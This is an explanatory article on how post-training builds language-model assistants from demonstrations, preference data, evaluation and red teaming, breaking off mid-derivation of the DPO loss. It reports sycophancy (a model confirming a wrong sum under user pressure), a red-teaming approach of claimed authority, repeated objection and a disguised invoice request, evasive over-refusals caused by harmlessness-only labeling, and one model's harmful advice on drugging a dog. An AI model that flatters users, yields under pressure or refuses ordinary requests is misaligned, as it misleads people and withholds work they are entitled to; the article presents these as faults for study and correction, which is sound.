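# How curated demonstrations, preference tuning, evaluation and red teaming work together in training language models

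## The four activities and what passes between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and code, usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on post-training. During post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

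Much of post-training consists of four activities. Developers show the model examples of good answers, collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model on them, measure its behavior on prepared tests, and deliberately try to make it fail. A common claim is that these activities complement each other and that none can replace another. Testing this claim requires knowing each activity's inputs and outputs, and where the outputs go next.

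### What a base model does with a question

A base model has gone through pretraining but none of the later stages, so it only continues text. Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, completes the sentence with Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. A 2026 course slide from the University of Washington shows a base model's response to "Q: What is 2+2? A:". The model writes "Four", adds a remark about differentiating it, and moves on to a Chinese passage about how fast one would have to move to catch up with light.

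Both base models had the fact. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain that prediction alone can produce such knowledge, because a network needs some grasp of multi-digit multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. But prediction alone does not ensure that a model answers a question, since the next line on a web page may be an answer or another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main base model, what a certain list in a short program was for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper would. They had chosen the prompt to show this fault, and they note that GPT-3 answers the question about half the time, which means that it can answer but users cannot count on it to do so.

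Marks and colleagues point out that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, because a helpful reply is then the likely next text. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Lambert adds that newer base models are more flexible than older ones because of better data mixtures and an extra training stage called midtraining, so the contrast was sharper in 2022 than it is now.

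### What goes in and what comes out

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that someone wrote, rewrote or verified as an example of good behavior. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce the answers in a set of demonstrations. This produces a new checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model at one point in its training. A project produces many checkpoints, and much of the work is choosing between them.

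Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a judgment of which is better. Developers either use the pairs to train a reward model, which can then score any answer, or train the assistant on them directly. Unlike a demonstration, a pair includes a worse answer for the model to move away from. On-policy answers are sampled from the model being trained rather than written by people or other models, so comparisons between them bear on the mistakes that model makes now. Reinforcement learning (RL) generates on-policy data at every step, because the model produces answers and training pushes it toward those that score well. Direct preference optimization takes less compute and needs no separate reward model, but it usually works from a fixed set of pairs, and Lambert classes it as not on-policy.

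Evaluation does not change the model. It takes a checkpoint, a list of known cases and a scoring rule, and produces an estimate of the failure rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model shows the unwanted behavior. The estimate holds for cases like those on the list.

Red teaming also starts from a checkpoint, but without a prepared list of test cases. A person or another model searches for inputs or situations in which the checkpoint fails, and collects these as new cases. They prove that the failures exist, but can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter them, because the searchers looked where they expected trouble.

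Preference tuning starts from a checkpoint trained on demonstrations, whose answers are good enough to be worth comparing. Evaluation helps developers decide which checkpoint to keep and where to collect more data. Red teaming supplies new test items for evaluation and new prompts for demonstrations and preference pairs. Evaluation and red teaming improve the model only when someone acts on their findings.

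Practitioners often call demonstrations "gold data", meaning answers that people trust as a standard. They use gold answers both as training examples and as answer keys for tests. The same item should not be used for both with the same model, because a correct reply to an item the model trained on may show only recall.

An answer counts as gold only to the extent that it has been soundly checked, whoever wrote it. In 2022 the writers were mostly contractors. By 2026 models write many of the answers, and people or programs then check or revise them. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes two recent systems, DeepSeek V3.2 and MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers first trained specialist models with RL and then fine-tuned a general model on what the specialists wrote. In a simpler technique, rejection sampling, the model writes many answers to each prompt, a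 reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune on the best. A high score from a reward model is weaker evidence that an answer is good than a check by someone who knows the subject or, in arithmetic, by a calculator.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

InstructGPT is the historical reference point for combining these activities. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and trained this family of models from GPT-3 in three steps.

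1. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 training prompts.
2. The contractors ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts, from four to nine answers at a time, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. One ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so there were far more pairs than prompts.
3. The team trained the fine-tuned model with an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to score well with the reward model, under a penalty for straying too far from where it started. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

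The second and third steps can repeat, with new comparisons collected on the current best model. In practice, most comparisons used answers from SFT models, and a smaller share used answers from models already trained with RL.

The steps depended on each other in ways the numbered list doesn't show. Customers seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so contractors wrote most of the prompts for the first step. In early 2021 OpenAI gave customers beta access to an early model trained on the contractors' demonstrations, and what customers typed into it became the main source of prompts for the ranking and RL steps. The reward model also helped the team choose the SFT checkpoint. The SFT model's prediction error on held-out demonstrations indicated overfitting after one pass through the data, but further passes kept raising both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings. The team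 trained for 16 passes and selected the checkpoint by reward model score. They also shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

For the main evaluation, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time, or 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Ratings were lowest for plain GPT-3 and rose for GPT-3 with such a prompt, then the SFT model, then the models trained with RL. A separate group that had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the first group, who had produced it, were not simply rewarding their own taste.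 Two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time, so a preference label is a much less reliable standard than the answer to a multiplication problem.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. It suggests for that reason that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

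It also made the models worse at some tasks. On public benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues found losses in reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP, which has questions that require counting or arithmetic), in choosing a sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and in translation from French. They reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL step. The scores below are for the models with 175 billion parameters, without worked examples in the prompt.

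| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

OpenAI calls such losses an "alignment tax". Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and in translation, and raised the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It recovered very little on DROP, where most of the loss already appears in the SFT column, so RL cannot be the whole explanation. The SFT column is a separately trained baseline, not the exact starting point of the RL runs. The contractors liked the models about equally well with and without the pretraining text, so a team that relied on preference ratings alone would have missed the regressions.

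Red teaming was not one of the three steps. Ouyang and colleagues mention it as future work, with labelers looking for the model's worst behavior and adding what they found to the training data. Later recipes repeat and reorder the InstructGPT steps. Llama 2 went through several rounds of RL in 2023, and Lambert and Timbers describe merged specialist models in 2026.

### One case in four forms

One of InstructGPT's remaining faults was that it tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set contained too few such prompts, and thought adversarial data collection could greatly reduce the problem.

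A simpler false premise shows how each activity would deal with such a fault. Suppose a user insists that 17 times 6 is 112 (it is 102) and asks the model to agree. Agreeing would be a clear case of sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, which Lambert lists among the known side effects of training on preferences. A base model might agree or disagree, since people in its training text sometimes hold their ground and sometimes give in to end an argument.

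The demonstration pairs the user's message with an answer worth imitating: 17 times 6 is 102, because 10 times 6 is 60, 7 times 6 is 42, and their sum is 102; carrying an extra ten would give 112. The answer corrects the user, shows the working and includes a possible explanation for the mistake. It is gold in the strict sense because anyone can check it.

For the preference pair, developers sample two answers to the same message from the current checkpoint. One gives 102 with the working, and the other apologizes and confirms 112. The annotator chooses the first, so the pair records both what to do and what to avoid. When the two answers are more alike, the pair is more instructive but easier to misjudge. If one answer gives 102 flatly and the other says there are different ways to look at it, an annotator who values modesty may pick the hedge. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT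 often hedged on simple questions for a similar reason, because they had instructed labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

The test item consists of the same message, the correct answer, 102, and a rule that the model fails if it affirms 112. One item is too little evidence to judge a model by, so evaluators would write a few hundred with other numbers and wordings. If the model failed 30 of 200, its failure rate would be 15%. Some items should have a user who is right and insists on it, since a model that contradicted everybody would otherwise get a perfect score. None of the items should appear among the demonstrations or the preference pairs.

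Red teaming starts from the cases the model passes. Suppose the model keeps its answer of 102 when the user objects once. A red teamer might then claim to be a mathematics teacher, repeat the objection for ten turns, say that a job depends on the answer, or stop arguing and ask for an invoice in which 17 items at 6 dollars come to 112. If the model writes the invoice with the wrong total and no comment, the red teamer has found a failure that the test's direct questions could not have detected. That exchange can become a new family of test items, and its prompt, paired with a corrected invoice, can become a demonstration.

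## Fine-tuning on curated demonstrations

The corrected invoice is one demonstration. Developers fine-tune on anywhere from a thousand demonstrations to several million, and they put much of their effort into choosing them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on exactly 1,000 examples, which they selected from websites or wrote themselves. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of small models for phones and laptops, most of which the company fine-tuned on 5.39 million examples from 67 sources.

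### Making the set

Curation starts with choosing prompts, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, known as the RLHF Book, recommends ones that resemble the tasks the finished model will face. Zhou and colleagues took 400 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 story premises from a Reddit writing forum and 50 prompts from an academic collection of tasks. They wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They sampled Stack Exchange evenly enough that programming questions would not crowd out those about cooking and travel.

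Each prompt then needs an answer. For the Stack Exchange questions, the team took the top answer if it had a score of at least 10, and dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. A forum reply that begins "I disagree with the comment above" may be excellent but still a poor example for an assistant. They also removed links and formatting code, changed wikiHow's usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer", and used a consistent tone in the answers they wrote themselves. For the thirteen of their prompts that were toxic or malicious, they wrote full or partial refusals with an explanation.

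In other datasets, models write the answers. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, code and science. When they compared sources of questions, they had the model DeepSeek-R1 answer every question, even those that already had a human answer.

Five million answers are too many for people to read, so at Liquid AI people read a sample from each candidate dataset and rejected some datasets outright. Several models then scored the answers in the remaining datasets for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with stricter thresholds for some sources than for others. No person has checked most of these demonstrations individually, so they are gold only in a weak sense. Further filters removed malformed examples, stock phrases and refusals. Removing refusals helps keep the model from declining too often, but it also removes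 examples like the thirteen that Zhou and colleagues deliberately added.

The company next removed duplicates in three passes, looking first for identical texts, then nearly identical ones, and finally texts with similar meanings. For the last pass, which removed the most, it compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts mean similar things. To keep test items out of the training set, it searched for word sequences that also occur in the benchmarks and compared meanings to catch paraphrases.

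Developers also have to decide how much of each topic to include. Liquid AI first tuned for each skill separately, to estimate how good the model could get at it, and then looked for a balance. In the mixture for most of its models, 26.6% of the examples were general, 17.1% were about following instructions, 10.1% about using tools and 7.4% about mathematics. Another 8.2% came from preference data, with only the preferred answer of each pair used as a demonstration. For its largest model, mathematics made up 26.2% of the mixture. The company also ordered the examples by difficulty. It had twelve models attempt questions with checkable answers, trained a predictor on their success rates, and started fine-tuning with the questions that most models could solve.

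### The loss on a three-token answer

Fine-tuning uses next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but applies it only to the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of $n$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_n$, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[-\ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\bigr]$$

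Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to answer token $y_i$, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The prompt serves as context, and the model is not trained to predict it.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 times 6 and the demonstration consists of three tokens: "102", a full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, so it is 0.341. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.145.

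During fine-tuning, the model always predicts each token from the demonstration text that precedes it. It therefore computes the probability of the full stop given "102", even if it would have generated "112" itself.

### What demonstrations teach well

The most basic thing a model learns from demonstrations is the format of a conversation. Developers wrap each message in markers that show whether the system, the user or the assistant is speaking, and these markers appear rarely or never in a base model's training data. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, readers fine-tune a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

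Tool calls are a similar case. A calculator or search program accepts a request only in an exact syntax, including the function name and arguments, and a demonstration shows every character of that request. Demonstrations are especially useful when the base model almost never produces the desired behavior. If it starts a tool call once in a billion attempts, RL would need about a billion samples to get one that could be rewarded. In a demonstration, the token that opens the call has a loss of 20.7 (the negative natural logarithm of one billionth), and the first training step raises its probability.

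A few examples can be enough for this kind of lesson. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues with several turns, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 such dialogues and trained again from the base model. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The team tested each model on only ten conversations and rated the replies themselves, but the change is too large to be explained by chance variation in the ratings.

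Safety was harder to teach. With only 13 refusals among its demonstrations, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when that intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, the model recommended a drug and discussed tablet sizes.

### Likeness to one answer

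In the three-token example, half of the probability for the first token went to something other than "102". Most of that half might have gone to "112", or to "The", which could begin the equally good answer "The answer is 102". The loss is 0.341 either way. Training lowers each alternative according to its current probability, whether it is right or wrong. Nothing in the data marks "112" as a mistake, whereas a preference pair could do so by including it as the rejected answer.

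Averaging over tokens makes this worse for long answers. Suppose the corrected invoice has 200 tokens and only one of them gives the total. A model that predicts the other 199 perfectly but gives the correct total a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 0.023. A correct invoice with a different layout could have a much higher loss. This helps to explain why loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. LIMA's answers, like InstructGPT's, improved while its loss on held-out text rose. Zhou and colleagues therefore picked the checkpoint by hand, between the fifth and tenth pass through the data, using 50 development prompts.

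When another model writes the demonstrations, there is a further difficulty. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course, shows that training on a teacher's text amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution $q$ and the student's distribution $p$:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)$$

The first term depends only on the teacher, so training can reduce only the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence grows very large when the teacher gives a continuation some probability and the student gives it almost none. The student therefore has to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write. A small student may give too much probability to continuations that the teacher rarely produces.

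### Errors that compound

Demonstrations consist of good answers, so the model is trained to continue text that is good so far. In use, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes. If it writes "7 times 6 is 52" halfway through the working, no demonstration has shown it how to continue from that error, and it may well add 60 and 52 and confirm the user's incorrect answer of 112. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

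Errors that a model cannot recover from do more damage in longer answers. Suppose a model strays from what it saw in training once in every 10,000 tokens and never recovers. An answer of 1,000 tokens has roughly a 10% chance of going wrong, on average about halfway through, so the expected number of spoiled tokens is about 50. An answer of 2,000 tokens is about twice as likely to go wrong and has twice as many tokens left to spoil when it does, so the expected number is close to 200.

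Lambert uses a general result from imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. If the learner errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's path, its total loss over $L$ steps can grow as $\epsilon L^2$. If the expert also corrects the learner on the learner's own path, the growth can fall to $\epsilon L$. Lambert warns that this is only an analogy for language models. In the theorem, each step is simply right or wrong, whereas a language model spreads probability over many tokens, several of which may be acceptable. The bound is also a worst case, and a model whose pretraining text includes people correcting themselves may recover from many slips.

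Developers can include some demonstrations of recovering from mistakes. The RLHF Book describes two ways to train on conversations with several turns, with the loss covering either all of the assistant's turns or only the last. If it covers only the last, an early turn could contain a wrong sum and the last turn its correction, and the model would learn to write the correction without learning to write the mistake. But someone has to guess in advance which mistakes the model will make. On-policy training avoids this because the model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes.

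### Facts the model does not know

A correct demonstration can still teach a bad habit. Suppose it gives the birthplace of an obscure composer, which the model did not learn in pretraining. The model could learn the birthplace, or it could learn to name a place whenever someone asks for one, even when it doesn't know the answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and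 tested the resulting models on other questions.

The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Performance on the development set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had done no harm, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the models had learned everything, and accuracy on the test questions had fallen in step with the share of unknown facts. A linear equation fitted the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

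$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

$N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%.

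The damage extended to facts that the model had known well. On questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, a model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two possible explanations from other studies. Fine-tuned models seem to answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered, and newly learned names become more probable even in contexts where they do not belong.

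Stopping early and filtering out unknown facts each reduced the problem. Models trained on facts that the base model got right only some of the time scored higher overall (43.6%) than those trained on facts it always got right (40.5%). The study covers only one model and one-line answers, and it uses wrong answers as a stand-in for hallucination. It also made fifty passes over the training data, far more than usual. Liquid AI made three, so the effect is probably smaller in an ordinary project.

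### How many demonstrations are enough

Zhou and colleagues used LIMA to argue for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with users. In their main test, crowd workers compared answers to 300 prompts. The workers preferred LIMA's answer or called a tie in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL on human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written answers.

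In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, ChatGPT graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than wikiHow's uniform ones, although the two sources also differ in other ways. Increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold made no clear difference.

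The RLHF Book accepts that a few thousand examples can substantially change a model's style and its scores on chat benchmarks. It rejects the wider hypothesis because these gains do not always carry over to harder skills, and because base models can learn long chains of reasoning through RL. The objection is fair, since graders who read single chat answers don't measure how good a model can become at mathematics.

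Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. With access to a model's parameters $\theta$, this is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

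where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $P$ a program that can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of demonstrations or a small change to the parameters, so all three become comparable in bits. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For three models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of at most 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which were school mathematics, translation and instruction following. Getting the most out of a model that had only gone through pretraining typically took megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same performance.

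So Zhou and colleagues were right that a little information produces much of the improvement, but the rest takes much more, as their critics argued. The result also means that post-training does more than choose a format, because it makes abilities that were hard to reach easy to reach.

Recent experiments on selecting demonstrations mostly favor small sets. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranks demonstrations by how much they help a model with other tasks when included as worked examples in its prompt. Models trained on the best 10% did better than models trained on the full set in nearly every test. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to extract what texts share, what is unique to each and where they conflict. Training on a tenth of the demonstrations greatly improved the model's performance, but using more than a quarter brought only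 modest further gains. These results show that many sets contain a lot of redundant or harmful material, though a larger set of equally good examples might still help.

What counts as a "good" example also needs to be defined. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted examples by various simple measures, divided them into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned on each group. The best predictor of an example's usefulness was its response ratio, the share of the example taken up by the answer. When the loss ignores the prompt, this is partly because an example with a long prompt and a short answer adds many tokens to the group but gives the model few to learn from.

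For reasoning, quantity clearly matters. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of their data pipeline at a time and usually fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples. The model had already gone through post-training, so they were adding a skill to an assistant. Some of their results contradict common advice:

- Questions from the two best code sources gave an average score of 41.3 across eight benchmarks, against 36.4 for a mixture of sixteen sources. Variety of sources did not make up for weaker questions.
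- Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, and made it much easier to enlarge the set.
- Discarding suspect answers brought no significant gain. In mathematics, keeping answers that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0, and keeping a random selection gave 41.6.
- The model QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on several of the benchmarks.

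Performance rose as the dataset grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, and the team then expanded it to 1.2 million. The final model scored 53% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition the team had not used to make decisions about its pipeline. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 38%. The team's data also did better than LIMO and s1.1, two sets of around 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning problems.

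The finding about suspect answers is hard to reconcile with the idea of gold data. One possible reason is that the hardest questions get the most wrong answers, so filtering for correctness also removes the most instructive questions. A long solution with a wrong final number can still contain much sound reasoning. It would be rash to assume the same of one-line factual answers, because a model can learn only the error from a wrong one.

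### Who should write the answers

Lambert thinks strong models now write better demonstrations at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. This became true only with models of about GPT-4's level. Models are also cheaper. In his lecture, Lambert estimates that a preference label costs between 1 and more than 10 dollars from a person and less than a cent from a model. The price gap is probably wider for demonstrations, because writing a full answer takes a person longer than choosing between two.

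| Writer | Cost | Known defects |
|---|---|---|
| People | High, and hard to scale | Uneven style; may state facts the model does not know |
| A stronger model | Low | Passes on the teacher's errors and habits; may also state facts the student does not know |
| The model itself, with filtering | Several samples and a score for each answer kept | Limited to what the model can already produce; a bad filter lets errors through; variety can shrink |

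The shrinking variety in the last row is called model collapse. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output loses rare facts and styles first, and its small mistakes accumulate. Lambert attributes this mainly to unfiltered training on a single model's text, and says that using human data and several teacher models, filtering, and removing duplicates largely prevent it.

The work of Gekhman and colleagues implies that training a model on its own correct answers should carry less risk of teaching it to guess, because facts it produced without help count as "known" by their definition. Answers from a stronger model lack this advantage, because they will often include facts that are not known to the student model.

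Even a model that generates its own training data needs some existing data to start from. *ALMA* (2024) began with the base version of Llama 3, about 5,000 existing demonstrations and 4,000 judgments of answer quality. The model used these to generate new prompts, answers and judgments, trained on them and repeated the process. It came close to the performance of Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3. The method needed the judgments as well as the demonstrations, because without a judge it could not have selected which generated answers to keep.

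## Preference data and preference tuning

Like ALMA, most post-training depends on judgments of answers, which developers usually collect as preference pairs.

### How people compare answers

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of The RLHF Book, describes the usual way to collect preferences. An annotator talks with the model, receives two answers to the latest message, and marks which is better and by how much. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for the first answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the second. An eight-point scale has no tie, so the annotator must choose. Developers commonly keep only which answer was better and discard the strength of the preference. For some datasets, judges instead rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, and developers pair the best answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

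Annotators work from detailed written instructions, and a small change to these can change how the model behaves. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer. "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as an answer can be, so workers probably chose such replies often, and the resulting assistant was evasive. In later tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer, among equally harmless answers, the one that explained the assistant's objection.

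Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor small. The vendor might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. The annotators should compare answers from the current model or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own patterns of writing. A team therefore can't stockpile comparisons for a model it will build much later.

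Judging is often easier than writing. Few annotators could write a good sonnet or a fast sorting program, but many could tell which of two sonnets is better or which of two programs runs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that expert demonstrations are often harder to collect than relative judgments. The preferred answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other. The advantage disappears when both answers look convincing and the annotator would have to redo the work to find the flaw, as with two long proofs that each contain one gap.

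### AI judges and written principles

Bai and colleagues replaced the human judges of harmlessness with a model. They wrote 16 short principles, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Their fine-tuned assistant wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts intended to provoke harmful replies. The judge, a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, received the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the two answers as options A and B. The team used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the label, so a pair could be labeled 80% for A rather than just A. They added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons, and used it to tune the assistant with RL.

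Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. It was also almost never evasive. However, the human labels came from a time when workers rewarded evasion, while the workers who judged the final models were told to prefer the less evasive answer. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from better instructions rather than from the AI judge.

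Anthropic still uses this approach in a much-changed form. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the values and behavior the company wants from its models. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data used to train the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

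AI judgments are far cheaper than human ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's judgments for the 271,000 prompts in Tülu 3's preference data at about $10,000. It also cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, though on different material.

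### From comparisons to a score

Because judges disagree, developers treat a comparison as evidence about quality and not as a fact. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so OpenAI could shift all of InstructGPT's scores by a constant without changing any prediction.

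Two independent judges agree with each other less often than each picks the better answer. If every pair of answers had a gap of 1, each judge would pick the better answer 73% of the time, and the two would agree on 61% of pairs (0.73² + 0.27²). InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 73% of pairs. To match that, each judge would have to pick the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.65.

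A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr)$$

If the preferred answer scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. The same loss works with soft labels like those of Bai and colleagues. A label of 80% for A pushes the score gap toward 1.39, where the sigmoid equals 0.8. When their judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and training on them produced more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.41.

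For the model $\pi$ in training, the RL step maximizes the average score minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the language model writes, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, and without the penalty the language model may settle on a single high-scoring answer.

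### Direct preference optimization

RL with a reward model requires developers to keep several networks running and to sample answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues removed both requirements. They started from a known result, that the best possible solution to the objective above is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer.

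They then solved the equation for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

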